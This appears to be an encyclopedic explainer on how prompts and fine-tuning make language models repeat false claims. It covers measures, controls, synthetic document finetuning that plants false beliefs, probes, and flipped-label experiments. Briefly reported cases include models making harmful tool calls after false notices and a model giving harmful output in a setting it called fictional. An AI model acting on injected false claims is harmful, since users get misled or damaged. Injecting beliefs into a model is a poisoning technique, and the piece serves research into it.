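# How in-context examples and fine-tuning change the propensity of language models to repeat false claims

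## What counts as repeating a false claim, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models, and all of them sometimes produce false statements. In some cases the model makes up the falsehood, such as a court case or a date that appears nowhere in its prompt or training text. Researchers call this fabrication, or hallucination. Often, though, the model repeats a false claim that was already in its training text or in a document that a user pasted into the conversation. How readily it does this depends on how the claim reached the model, and the measured size of the effect depends heavily on what the experimenters count as repetition.

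### Text prediction, prompts and training

A model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $a$ of $n$ tokens after a question $q$ is therefore a product:

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

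A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher values, it sometimes picks others, so the same question can get a true answer on one run and a false one on the next.

These probabilities depend on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. An algorithm runs the model over existing text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Pretraining does this with an enormous body of web pages and other writing. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of text, and is usually called instruction tuning when that text teaches the model to follow requests in a chat format. The prompt is everything in the model's input when it produces an answer: the user's question,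 any pasted documents, the earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a system prompt, which is a block of instructions from whoever operates the service.

Someone who wants a model to say that Berlin is the capital of France can put the claim in the prompt or fine-tune the model on text that asserts it. Either way, it is an injected claim. In the prompt, it can appear as a plain statement or through in-context examples, which are questions with answers for the model to imitate. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its influence ends with the conversation. Training on a sentence changes the weights slightly, and the change carries over into every later conversation, including those in which nobody raises the subject. An injected claim usually contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can answer from its weights alone.

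### Why imitation produces falsehoods

Training rewards a model for predicting the token that a human writer put next, whether or not the text is true. People write many false things, so the model can learn to repeat them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors imitative falsehoods and introduces a test for them.

Lin and colleagues define an imitative falsehood as a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution. They contrast two errors by GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). This was a failure to learn, because the model had not generalized from the many correct multiplications in its training text. GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which is an imitative falsehood. On their account, the learning had worked in this case. People write the claim often enough that it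 has a high likelihood in the training text, so a model that predicts such text well will produce it.

Larger models fit their training text better, so they should make fewer arithmetic slips but produce more imitative falsehoods. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Within model families, the larger models were mostly less truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 made a remark about glass and reflections, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

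Lin and colleagues tested their first draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, then used that experience to write 380 more. This process could have favored phrasings that trip up GPT-3, but three checks seem enough to rule out odd syntax as the main cause of the results. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although the questions were not filtered against them. Larger models did better on control questions, which changed one to three words of the originals to make ordinary trivia. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores. Lin and colleagues concede that weaknesses tied to meaning are harder to exclude.

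The TruthfulQA scores are now dated, since they describe models from 2021, most of which had no instruction tuning. The argument is less dated, and it also applies beyond the benchmark's strictly zero-shot setting, in which models received no further training and saw no examples from the test in the prompt. TruthfulQA therefore measures falsehoods that a model already learned in pretraining. But if a model produces whatever is likely given its training text and its prompt, then adding a thousand sentences to the training text that say the capital of France is Berlin should make that answer more likely, and so should a prompt containing a series of questions with wrong answers. Experiments have to establish how large these effects are, and describing them requires more precise terms than "true" and "false".

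### Mentioning, endorsing, rejecting and acting

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) injected into a model the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). Such a claim can appear in a model's output in at least four ways. The example sentences in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Example output | Contains the claim | Asserts it as true | Rejects it | Acts on it |
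|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Some recipes give 450 °F as the standard for cakes, others 350 °F." | yes | no | no | no |
| Endorsement | "The standard temperature for baking a cake is 450 °F." | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rejection | "Cakes do not bake at 450 °F; the standard is 350 °F." | yes | no | yes | no |
| Action | "Your cake program is ready, and the oven is heating to 450 °F." | only the number | no | no | yes |

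A program that searches outputs for "450 °F" finds it in all four rows, so it would give the same score to a model that debunks the claim every time and one that asserts it every time. The TruthfulQA rule can instead miss cases where a model relies on the claim. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so the rejection, the noncommittal mention and even "No comment" all pass. A judge who looks strictly at assertions would also pass the last row, because the oven really is heating to 450 °F, even though that temperature will burn the cake.

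Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, ran into the keyword problem when they trained models on false capitals, because one response can name both the true and the false city. So they sorted every generated answer into one of six categories: truth, injected falsehood, conflicting assertions, abstention, other answer, or invalid response. Counting mentions is still useful when it doesn't matter which side the response takes. Slocum and colleagues did this to measure how often a trained-in topic comes up where it is irrelevant.

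Experiments also show that the four outcomes do not always rise and fall together. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. Each model first rated how credible the notice was, then received a user's request along with simulated tools. Even when a model had rated a notice untrustworthy (3 or lower on a seven-point scale), it made the harmful tool call in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Tian and Rizoiu found the reverse. After heavy false training, their eight models preferred the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct probes, but false choices in a guessing game that depended on the same facts rose by no more than 14.4 percentage points over truthful training. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated articles that return as source material for later articles, and found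 that false claims became more frequent while endorsement of them fell.

"Repetition" is best used for any output that contains the false claim, and "endorsement" for the narrower case where the output asserts the claim as true. Many of the differences between published figures come from mixing the two.

### The susceptibility rate

For false information in the prompt, the most common measure looks at questions that the model gets right when left alone. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, call it the Misinformation Susceptibility Rate. Let $K$ be the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no document in the prompt, and $F$ the set on which, once the prompt contains misinformation, it picks the wrong answer that the misinformation supports. Then

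$$\text{susceptibility rate} = \frac{|K \cap F|}{|K|} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a model correctly answers 800 of 1,000 test questions unaided. With the misinformation in the prompt, it switches to the injected answer on 240 of those 800, so the rate is 240/800, or 30%. The other 200 questions are excluded because errors on them might come from ignorance. Switches to a third answer that the misinformation did not support do not count toward the 240.

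Each model's rate is calculated over the questions it originally answered correctly, so models with the same rate can differ in how many new errors they make. A weaker model that knows 400 answers and then gets 120 of them wrong also scores 30%, though it has made half as many new errors. The choice of questions also affects the rate. Han and colleagues used a dataset that its makers had restricted to questions GPT-4 answers easily without help, so their rates concern well-known facts. Some of the questions were yes-or-no questions, where the injected answer is the only wrong one. Any error on these counts as repeating the false claim, so some of the apparent susceptibility will be random variation between runs.

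### The injected-answer preference

For models that have been through false training, it is possible to skip the generated text and read the probabilities directly. Tian and Rizoiu compare two candidate answers, the true one $o$ and the injected one $\tilde{o}$. Write $\bar{L}(a \mid q)$ for the log probability of answer $a$ after prompt $q$, averaged over the tokens of the answer so that a long name does not lose merely for being long. The injected-answer preference is

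$$r = \frac{e^{\bar{L}(\tilde{o} \mid q)}}{e^{\bar{L}(o \mid q)} + e^{\bar{L}(\tilde{o} \mid q)}}$$

The ratio $r$ runs from 0 to 1, and the model fails the probe when $r$ exceeds one half. Tian and Rizoiu stress that $r$ does not estimate how often the model will state the false claim. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 3% and "Paris" 1%, each as a single token, with the other 96% spread over continuations like "a" or "one". Then $r$ is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, but "Berlin" would be the next word only about 3% of the time.

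Scoring each fact as pass or fail at $r = 0.5$ discards a lot of information. In one of their experiments, a small model (half a billion weights) saw 500 false statements per country. For the facts that still passed afterward, the average gap between the injected and the true log probability had moved from −18.4 ($r$ of about one in a hundred million) to −0.15 ($r = 0.46$). The facts that failed finished at +0.30 ($r = 0.57$). Scoring the first group as "correct" and the second as "wrong" exaggerates the small difference between them and hides the large shift in both.

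The preference can also understate a model's tendency to write false claims. In three model families, some generated answers asserted the false capital even though the true one had the higher score. No answer asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher. At least in those runs, then, a passing score was a less reliable sign of what the model would write than a failing score.

### Belief rates

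When the output is free text, recent work usually uses another language model as a judge to classify it. The belief rate is the share of responses that the judge classifies as going along with the injected claim. The word "belief" is shorthand, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) explicitly defines a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does.

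Studies apply quite different rules under this one name. Slocum and colleagues have the judge decide whether a response fits the false version of the fact or the true one better, and they discard ambiguous responses:

$$B_1 = \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

Sutradhar and Roger put the false fact into a tagged field of the system prompt and demand more. A response counts only if it acts on the fact and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, in the answer or in the reasoning that precedes it:

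$$B_2 = \frac{n_{\text{false, prompt not cited}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 60 go along with the false claim, 20 follow the truth and 20 are ambiguous. Of the 60, 25 add something like "according to the facts provided". For these same responses, the first rule gives a rate of 75% (60/80) and the second gives 35% (35/100). The gap can be wider with a real model. When the unmodified Qwen3-8B goes along with a false claim in the tag, its responses almost always cite the prompt as the source, so its rate under the second rule is close to zero on most tests.

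Discarding responses also makes the models harder to compare. Slocum and colleagues report that, on events after the model's training data ends, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned one about a fifth of the time. Their rates cover only the remaining answers, so each model's rate is based on a different subset. The rates also miss part of the effect of the training, which made the model more willing to answer.

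### Presence without rejection

A measure from Liu suits text that other people or models will read and reuse. For each article, let $P$ be 1 if the complete false claim appears (with its actor, event and scope) and 0 otherwise. Let $R$ be 1 if the article explicitly rejects the claim, and $E$ be 1 if it endorses it. Then

$$U = P\,(1 - R)$$

is 1 exactly when the article carries the whole claim and does not reject it. An article that leaves the error out gets $U = 0$. So does one that quotes the error in order to dismiss it. An article that adopts the false account gets $U = 1$, and so does one that attributes it to somebody and leaves the dispute open.

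That open dispute is the reason for the measure. Suppose two articles report where a briefing took place. One gives only the correct city, and the other gives two cities without saying which is right. Neither endorses the error, so both have $E = 0$. An audit of endorsements would therefore rate them the same, even though only the second exposes the next writer to the wrong city.

One has to compute $U$ for each article and then average the results. If five of ten articles contain the claim and all five reject it, $P$ and $R$ both average 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true value of $U$ is zero.

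### What a sound experiment compares

All of these numbers need a baseline, starting with the same model without the injection. The susceptibility rate already includes this comparison, but belief rates don't, and their baselines can be surprisingly high. Slocum and colleagues found that an unmodified model already favored many of their false claims about recent events. These claims denied newsworthy events that had really happened. Such events tend to be surprising, so the false version sounded more plausible.

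The effect of fine-tuning on false claims should be measured against a matched truthful control, which is a model given the same amount and form of training with true statements in place of the false ones. An untouched model is too weak a comparison, because further training on almost anything changes a model. Tian and Rizoiu used false and truthful training sets with the same number of rows in the same order, the same templates and the same random seed. The sets differed only in which capital the target sentences named. After training on false capitals, one nine-billion-weight model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, was 4.39 points below the original model's. That would look like general damage from misinformation, but the truthfully trained model's accuracy had also fallen, by 4.08 points. The difference between the two trained models (false minus truthful)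 was −0.31 points, with a 95% interval from −0.855 to +0.235, which is compatible with no difference. In other runs with the same kind of control, truthfully trained models answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the decisions they had to write out. Without the control, that failure would also have looked like an effect of false content.

Even two truthfully trained models disagree with each other somewhat, simply because their random seeds differ. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second truthful model. Call the truthful models A and B and the falsely trained one P, and let $T(X,Y)$ be the share of cases in which model X is right and model Y picks the injected answer. The effect they report is the excess over ordinary disagreement:

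$$T_{\text{excess}} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(A,B) + T(B,A)\right]$$

Few studies go this far, and small effects from studies that do not deserve some suspicion.

When a test puts false information in the prompt, it also needs matched prompts with legitimate information. Kanaan and colleagues paired each of their 196 false notices with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization. Without the legitimate notices, a model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe. In the same study, asking for a credibility rating beforehand changed how often models acted, so the measurement can affect the behavior being measured.

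The test questions should also lie outside the training material, because otherwise a high score may reflect little more than memorized sentences. Studies differ in how far they separate the two. Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game never occurs in the training text, so any effect on it must come from training on the plain statements. Sutradhar and Roger tested their model on facts it had never trained on, but the same generator wrote both the training and test facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the trend held at a lower level. That level is probably the better guide to how the method performs on unfamiliar material.

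Finally, people should check the labels without knowing which model produced which text. In the capitals study, two annotators, blind to the training condition, labeled all 660 answers from the heavily trained models and agreed on 656. Their κ, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.988 out of a possible 1. The four disagreements were about whether an answer was invalid or merely "other", so they did not affect the main result. Agreement was much lower when two of Kanaan and colleagues' annotators sorted generated news items into four grades of factual accuracy. Their κ was 0.151, barely above chance, though they agreed completely on whether an item was problematic. Judging whether a sentence names Berlin as the capital is far easier than judging whether a paragraph is true, and results based on the easier kind of label deserve more weight.

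### Believing a claim or playing along

A more basic doubt about belief rates is that a model can produce every output a judge looks for while treating the claim as a game. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a LessWrong post, makes this case with an experiment that fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 10,000 model-written documents saying that honey spoils quickly. This method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Four tests then measured the belief: a multiple-choice question without the true answer among the options, a multiple-choice question with it, an open question on the topic, and a direct comparison of the true and false versions in which the model could reason about which is right.

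For comparison, the original model, without fine-tuning, scored 100% on all four tests when given a system prompt that opened "Pretend that the following false fact is true". Prompting with ten in-context examples of going along with absurd claims also produced higher scores than fine-tuning on all four, presumably because the examples amount to the same instruction. A model can therefore get a perfect score even when its prompt states that the claim is false.

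The post also contains the best reply to its own argument, which is that a belief test may work well as long as nobody tells the model to pretend, just as a pregnancy test is a good test even though adding hormones to the sample can fool it. The author accepts this for models in ordinary use. The reply is weaker for research on methods for injecting claims, where a method may succeed precisely because it works as a hidden instruction to pretend. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem about models that receive a false scenario in the prompt. It is unclear whether such a model is taking the scenario as real, writing fiction, or acting, as a stage actor does when saying false things without meaning to fool anyone.

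The ambiguity remains after training. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a short research note, describes fine-tuning a model on documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The fine-tuned model still acted to a moderate extent as though X were true, at least when X was harmless. The effect did not appear when the statement was only in the prompt.

Whether a model is playing along with a false claim or has absorbed it matters for predicting its behavior, though it makes no difference to a user who reads a wrong baking temperature. A model that is playing along should stop repeating the claim once the context no longer calls for it. If the model has absorbed the claim, it should be harder to correct and should keep using the claim where nobody has mentioned it. The proposed ways of telling the two apart are based on these predictions.

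One method is to challenge the model. Slocum and colleagues ran the "pretend" prompt through their own tests. It scored well on plain questions but poorly when a further instruction told the model to scrutinize its own reasoning, while models trained on documents mostly held to their claims under such pressure. The LessWrong post reports that its "pretend" prompt still scored at or near 100% after an added line saying that the model had just been trained on something false. Both used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the difference in results most likely comes from the wording. Slocum and colleagues' instruction also tells the model to answer "according to what you actually believe", which cancels an order to pretend, whereas the shorter line does not. A challenge can stop the model from pretending only if the wording makes clear that the challenge is not part of the pretence.

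Defending a false claim when challenged is weak evidence that a model believes it if the model was trained to play a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures, presented a claim from the period as the model's own statement, such as that the ether transmits light, and then objected that many experts disagree. Models fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers took on the identity almost perfectly (98.4%) but stood by such claims only 14.2% of the time. A more thorough method, which trains a character from a written constitution, raised that to 62.3%. This test would count only the second group as believing the claims, but that group could equally be playing its part better.

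Another approach is to ask indirect questions. Instead of asking for the baking temperature, a tester can ask for a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run, or have the model write code for a smart oven. This catches a model that has only learned to recite a sentence. It is much less effective at catching a model that is playing a role, because a model that does this well works out what its character would do. Slocum and colleagues found that models with the false fact only in their system prompt also carried it into such tasks. The LessWrong author tried questions where playing along would do harm, hoping that a model would drop the role sooner than hurt someone. The injected claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the test questions came from a user about to drink it. The highest score was only about 20%, from the "pretend" prompt. The author suspects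 too little fine-tuning, and a commenter suspects faulty training documents. The persona note reports a more encouraging result, in which adoption of X fell sharply when X would harm the user. But the author also saw another model, DeepSeek's R1, produce harmful output in a setting that its own reasoning described as fictional, so questions involving harm can at best only partly separate role-play from belief.

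The remaining measure is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to separate true statements from false ones. They then apply it to the injected claim. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. The 300-answer fine-tuning raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by just 0.05, and the constitution method raised them by 0.124. For contrast, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model harmful across many topics. In those models, the scores of denials and endorsements of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, yet the models defended false claims 56% of the time, slightly less than the constitution-trained characters did. The claims differed between the groups, so the comparison is rough,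 but it suggests that the challenge test and the probe measure different things.

Probe results also conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what a model says with little change to its internal representations. Slocum and colleagues found that standard probes classified most prompted false claims as true, although models abandoned the same claims when challenged. The results may differ because asserting a specific claim in a prompt affects a model differently from describing a character who would have believed it. More fundamentally, nobody is sure what the probes detect. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that they may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) described the effort to infer beliefs from activations and behavior as pre-paradigmatic, and the conflicting results since then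 give little reason to revise that assessment.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point toward. They counted how often the lens showed words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while a model produced its answer. When the tag contained a false fact, these words appeared well above their normal level in the original model. In a model trained to accept tagged facts, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. Sutradhar and Roger added this measure because they no longer trusted the belief rate. One version of their training had rewarded the model for following the fact without citing the prompt, which is what the belief rate measures, and a measure is weak evidence once it has been a training target. The lens avoids that problem, but it may not show the word "false" when a model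 treats a claim as fiction. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which hints that models may represent some injected claims more like suppositions than like true or false statements.

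## Wrong answers given as examples in the prompt

A prompt can make a model more likely to make a false claim even if the prompt doesn't contain that claim. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) predicted that a model that sees false text will be more likely to continue with false text, because it has learned to imitate text whether or not the text is correct. Later experiments mostly support this prediction, but the effect ranges from none to more than nine wrong answers in ten.

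### A prefix that misled one model in six

Burns and colleagues wanted to try the method they were developing for reading the truth from a model's activations on a model whose outputs were false. So they put seven questions with absurd answers before their test questions. According to these answers, telescopes work by beams that the eye emits, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The test questions were on unrelated subjects and came from ten datasets. Each had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.

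Of six models, only UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, did much worse, falling from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy. The other five models' accuracy changed by about three points at most, and two of them, GPT-J and RoBERTa, improved slightly.

Even UnifiedQA may not have been imitating falsehood. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the same prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. They also looked at the words the model ranked most probable after a film review. Without the prefix, these were "positive", "negative" and their synonyms. With it, many were irrelevant, and a good number were numerals, like several of the answers in the prefix. The model seems to have imitated the form of the answers rather than their falsehood. Seven strange answers on unrelated subjects are also a weak test of the prediction, so the resistance of the other five models is little evidence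 of how a longer or more relevant series would affect them.

The prefix made UnifiedQA's answers worse, but the accuracy of the method that read its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method's accuracy did not drop when it used activations from the encoder, which processes the input, but it fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used activations from the decoder, which produces the output. The prefix therefore seems to have acted late in the computation.

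### Forty examples with permuted labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, ran a much stronger version of the test. They used 14 datasets in which a model sorts short texts into classes, for example by sentiment, news topic or whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt contained up to 40 in-context examples, followed by a new text to classify. In the truthful condition, every example had its correct label. In the false condition, they shifted the labels in a cycle, so that, for example, every sports story was labeled business and every business story science. The errors within a prompt were therefore consistent, and a model could learn them as a rule.

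For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 such prompts and measured accuracy against the true labels. They also corrected for a model's known tendency to favor one label regardless of the text. With two classes, they counted an answer as correct if the true label's probability was higher than that label's median probability over the whole dataset.

For GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, accuracy after 40 examples was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. On most datasets this gap grew with the number of examples. The gap was 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 when half the labels were correct and half permuted. More wrong labels thus lowered accuracy further, but consistent errors lowered it about twice as much as random ones.

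Halawi and colleagues tested whether accuracy dropped only because the examples had confused the model. In the nine datasets with more than two classes, they counted how often GPT-J chose the specific wrong label that the examples called for. This share rose steadily and had doubled by the fortieth example, so the model was following the false rule at least part of the time.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

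They then asked at what stage of the computation the wrong answer appears. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ converts the final hidden state $h_L$ into a score for each possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this last step early, to the hidden state after some earlier layer $\ell$:

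$$\text{logits}^{\,\ell} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model already applies at this point. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The logit lens needs no extra training, which is an advantage over a probe, because a probe can find information in the hidden state even if the model never uses it. The logit lens finds only information in the form that the model itself converts into words.

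In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted examples. It then diverged at nearly the same depth on almost every dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this depth the critical layer and define it as the point where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with permuted ones. With permuted examples, stopping the model early therefore gave better answers than running all its layers, a pattern they call overthinking.

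Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. Halawi and colleagues switched off the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, or both in the late layers of three models. The figures are average accuracies in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted, late layers off | Permuted, late heads off | Permuted, late feed-forward blocks off |
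|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 54.2 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helps as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the feed-forward blocks barely helps. This is good evidence that heads attending to the examples bring in the false labels. But GPT-J is the clearest case. For GPT-NeoX, all the differences from the full model are smaller than the standard error. Halawi and colleagues report overthinking in all 11 models they tested, including three with instruction tuning, but they chose the stopping layer separately for each model, which somewhat overstates the benefit of stopping early. Stopping early also doesn't fully undo the damage. With its late layers off, GPT-J still scored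 64.0% after correct examples, about 16 points more than after permuted ones.

### False induction heads

Earlier research on transformers described induction heads, which attend to what followed a previous occurrence of the current pattern and make it more likely to be repeated. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some heads in late layers do this with false labels. When the model has to label "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic", which are both "sport", and make "sport" a more likely output.

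They gave every head a score for this behavior. Let $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays to the label of example $i$ while the model is processing the new text $x$. The score is

$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class as } x} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of possible labels. Suppose there are three labels, and a head puts 60% of its attention on labels that follow other plants and 10% on labels that follow animals or sports. Its score is 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over balanced examples scores zero. The high scores first appeared around the critical layers, which fits the idea but doesn't prove that these heads cause anything.

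To test for a causal effect, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had picked the heads using only a toy dataset of plants, animals and sports, so the heads seem to have the same function across tasks. They also checked what the five heads write into the hidden state. On average, the heads raised the score of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the true one, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five.

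More than 60% of the gap remained, which Halawi and colleagues suggest is because they missed some of the components or because zeroing a head itself disturbs the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives another reason to think these heads are only part of the explanation. It ran flipped-label tests on state-space models, which have no attention heads, as well as on transformers and hybrids of the two. On tasks that require understanding a given text, all of them learned the flipped labels to some degree, although the attention-based models gained most from additional examples. So a model can evidently imitate false examples without attention heads, though transformers may use them to do so.

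Permuted labels may not count as falsehoods, since a reader who sees forty sports stories labeled "business" might conclude that "business" means sports here. Halawi and colleagues tested this on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with the letters A and B. If the model were only learning new names, its intermediate layers should make similar predictions with either set of labels. With the real words, the intermediate layers leaned toward the true label before the late layers overrode it, but with letters the intermediate predictions were no better than chance. The meaning of the labels therefore plays a part, at least for GPT-J on this dataset, though classifying reviews is very different from stating facts.

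### False sums and wrong facts

Two small experiments published on the aizi Substack come closer to testing factual claims. In the first, GPT-4 was given a series of false sums followed by one to complete, as in "6+3=10. 1+3=18. 5+6=13. 6+7=4. 7+4=". The number of false sums ranged from 0 to 1,024, with 100 prompts for each number tested. Errors rose until there were about 32 false sums, then fell, then rose again, but never exceeded 38 in 100.

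The second used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023 and questions such as "Apples are (red/blue)". The prompt contained between 0 and 10 earlier questions, each followed by the wrong word as the model's own reply. The blogger registered the design in advance and tried ten different additions to the system prompt, mostly with 100 runs for each combination. Under seven of them, including "You always answer questions correctly", the model made almost no errors after one or two wrong answers, but the error rate then rose roughly linearly to about 70% after ten. Telling the model that it had an IQ of 1,000 made no detectable difference.

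Two other additions had a much stronger effect. One told the model to be consistent with its previous answer, right or wrong. The other told it to choose at the outset between a character who is always right and one who is always wrong. In both cases the error rate passed 90% by the fourth wrong answer. The tenth addition told the model to answer incorrectly, and it did so more than 95% of the time from the start.

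These figures come from a corrected version of the experiment. In the first version, the error rate stayed below 15% unless the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, and the blogger concluded that earlier wrong answers had little effect. *I was wrong simulator theory is real* explains the mistake. OpenAI's interface gives every message a role, which is "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The code had sent the earlier wrong answers as system messages, so the model had no wrong answers of its own to continue. The blogger also retracted *Study 1b this one weird trick does not cause incorrectness*, a follow-up with true-or-false questions that used the same code.

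The format probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. The GPT-3.5 test offered only two words to choose from, so "pick the other one" was an easy rule, and ten examples may be enough to establish it. The false sums followed no rule, because the blogger had drawn each wrong total at random. They also appeared in a single block of text, whereas the GPT-3.5 test presented the errors as the model's earlier replies. The sums were tested on a different model, GPT-4, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

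### Inferring what kind of author wrote the text

One explanation is that the model predicts text as if it were inferring what kind of author wrote it. Training text comes from many kinds of writers, some careful, some ignorant, some joking. A model has to adjust to the writer to predict such text well, and a run of wrong answers is evidence that the writer will get the next one wrong too. Bloggers call a broad version of this idea simulator theory. Academic papers usually describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

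Suppose there are only two kinds of author. A reliable one ($T$) gives a wrong answer with probability $e$, and an unreliable one ($F$) with probability $f$. If the answers are independent, then after $k$ wrong answers in a row

$$\frac{P(F \mid k)}{P(T \mid k)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(T)} \left(\frac{f}{e}\right)^{k}$$

and the probability that the next answer is also wrong is $f\,P(F \mid k) + e\,P(T \mid k)$. For illustration, let one author in a thousand be unreliable, with $f = 0.9$ and $e = 0.02$. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds by 45.

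| Wrong answers so far | Probability of an unreliable author | Probability that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 67% | 61% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The calculation gets the general shape right. A model that initially assigns a high probability to correct answers should still make few errors after the first wrong answer or so, then make many more, and GPT-3.5 did roughly that. But the calculated error rate rises sharply within two wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 under most prompts took ten to reach 70%. Giving each answer less weight reduces this mismatch, and the justification is that answers in the same list are not independent evidence. If each counts for a quarter, the calculated error rate is 3% after two wrong answers, 61% after eight and 84% after ten, which is much closer. However, that weight was chosen afterward to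 fit the data, and with enough freedom of this kind the account could match almost any rising curve.

The role mix-up is better support, because nobody tuned anything to get it. The same wrong words had a large effect when they appeared as the assistant's answers and almost none when they appeared as system messages. If the model is in effect inferring who is speaking, another speaker's errors should have little bearing on its own next reply. The blogger draws this conclusion too, but grants that several other explanations fit. One is that training on chats makes a model stay consistent with its own earlier turns, without inferring anything about authors. A commenter similarly objected that this was a heavily fine-tuned chat model, and that the account is easier to test on a model that has only been pretrained.

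Halawi and colleagues' results fit a version of the account in which the model allows for authors with many different error rates. Accuracy changed smoothly between the two extremes when prompts had 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% false labels, as one would expect under this version. GPT-J also preferred the particular wrong label used in the examples, so under this account the model must also infer what kind of mistake the author makes.

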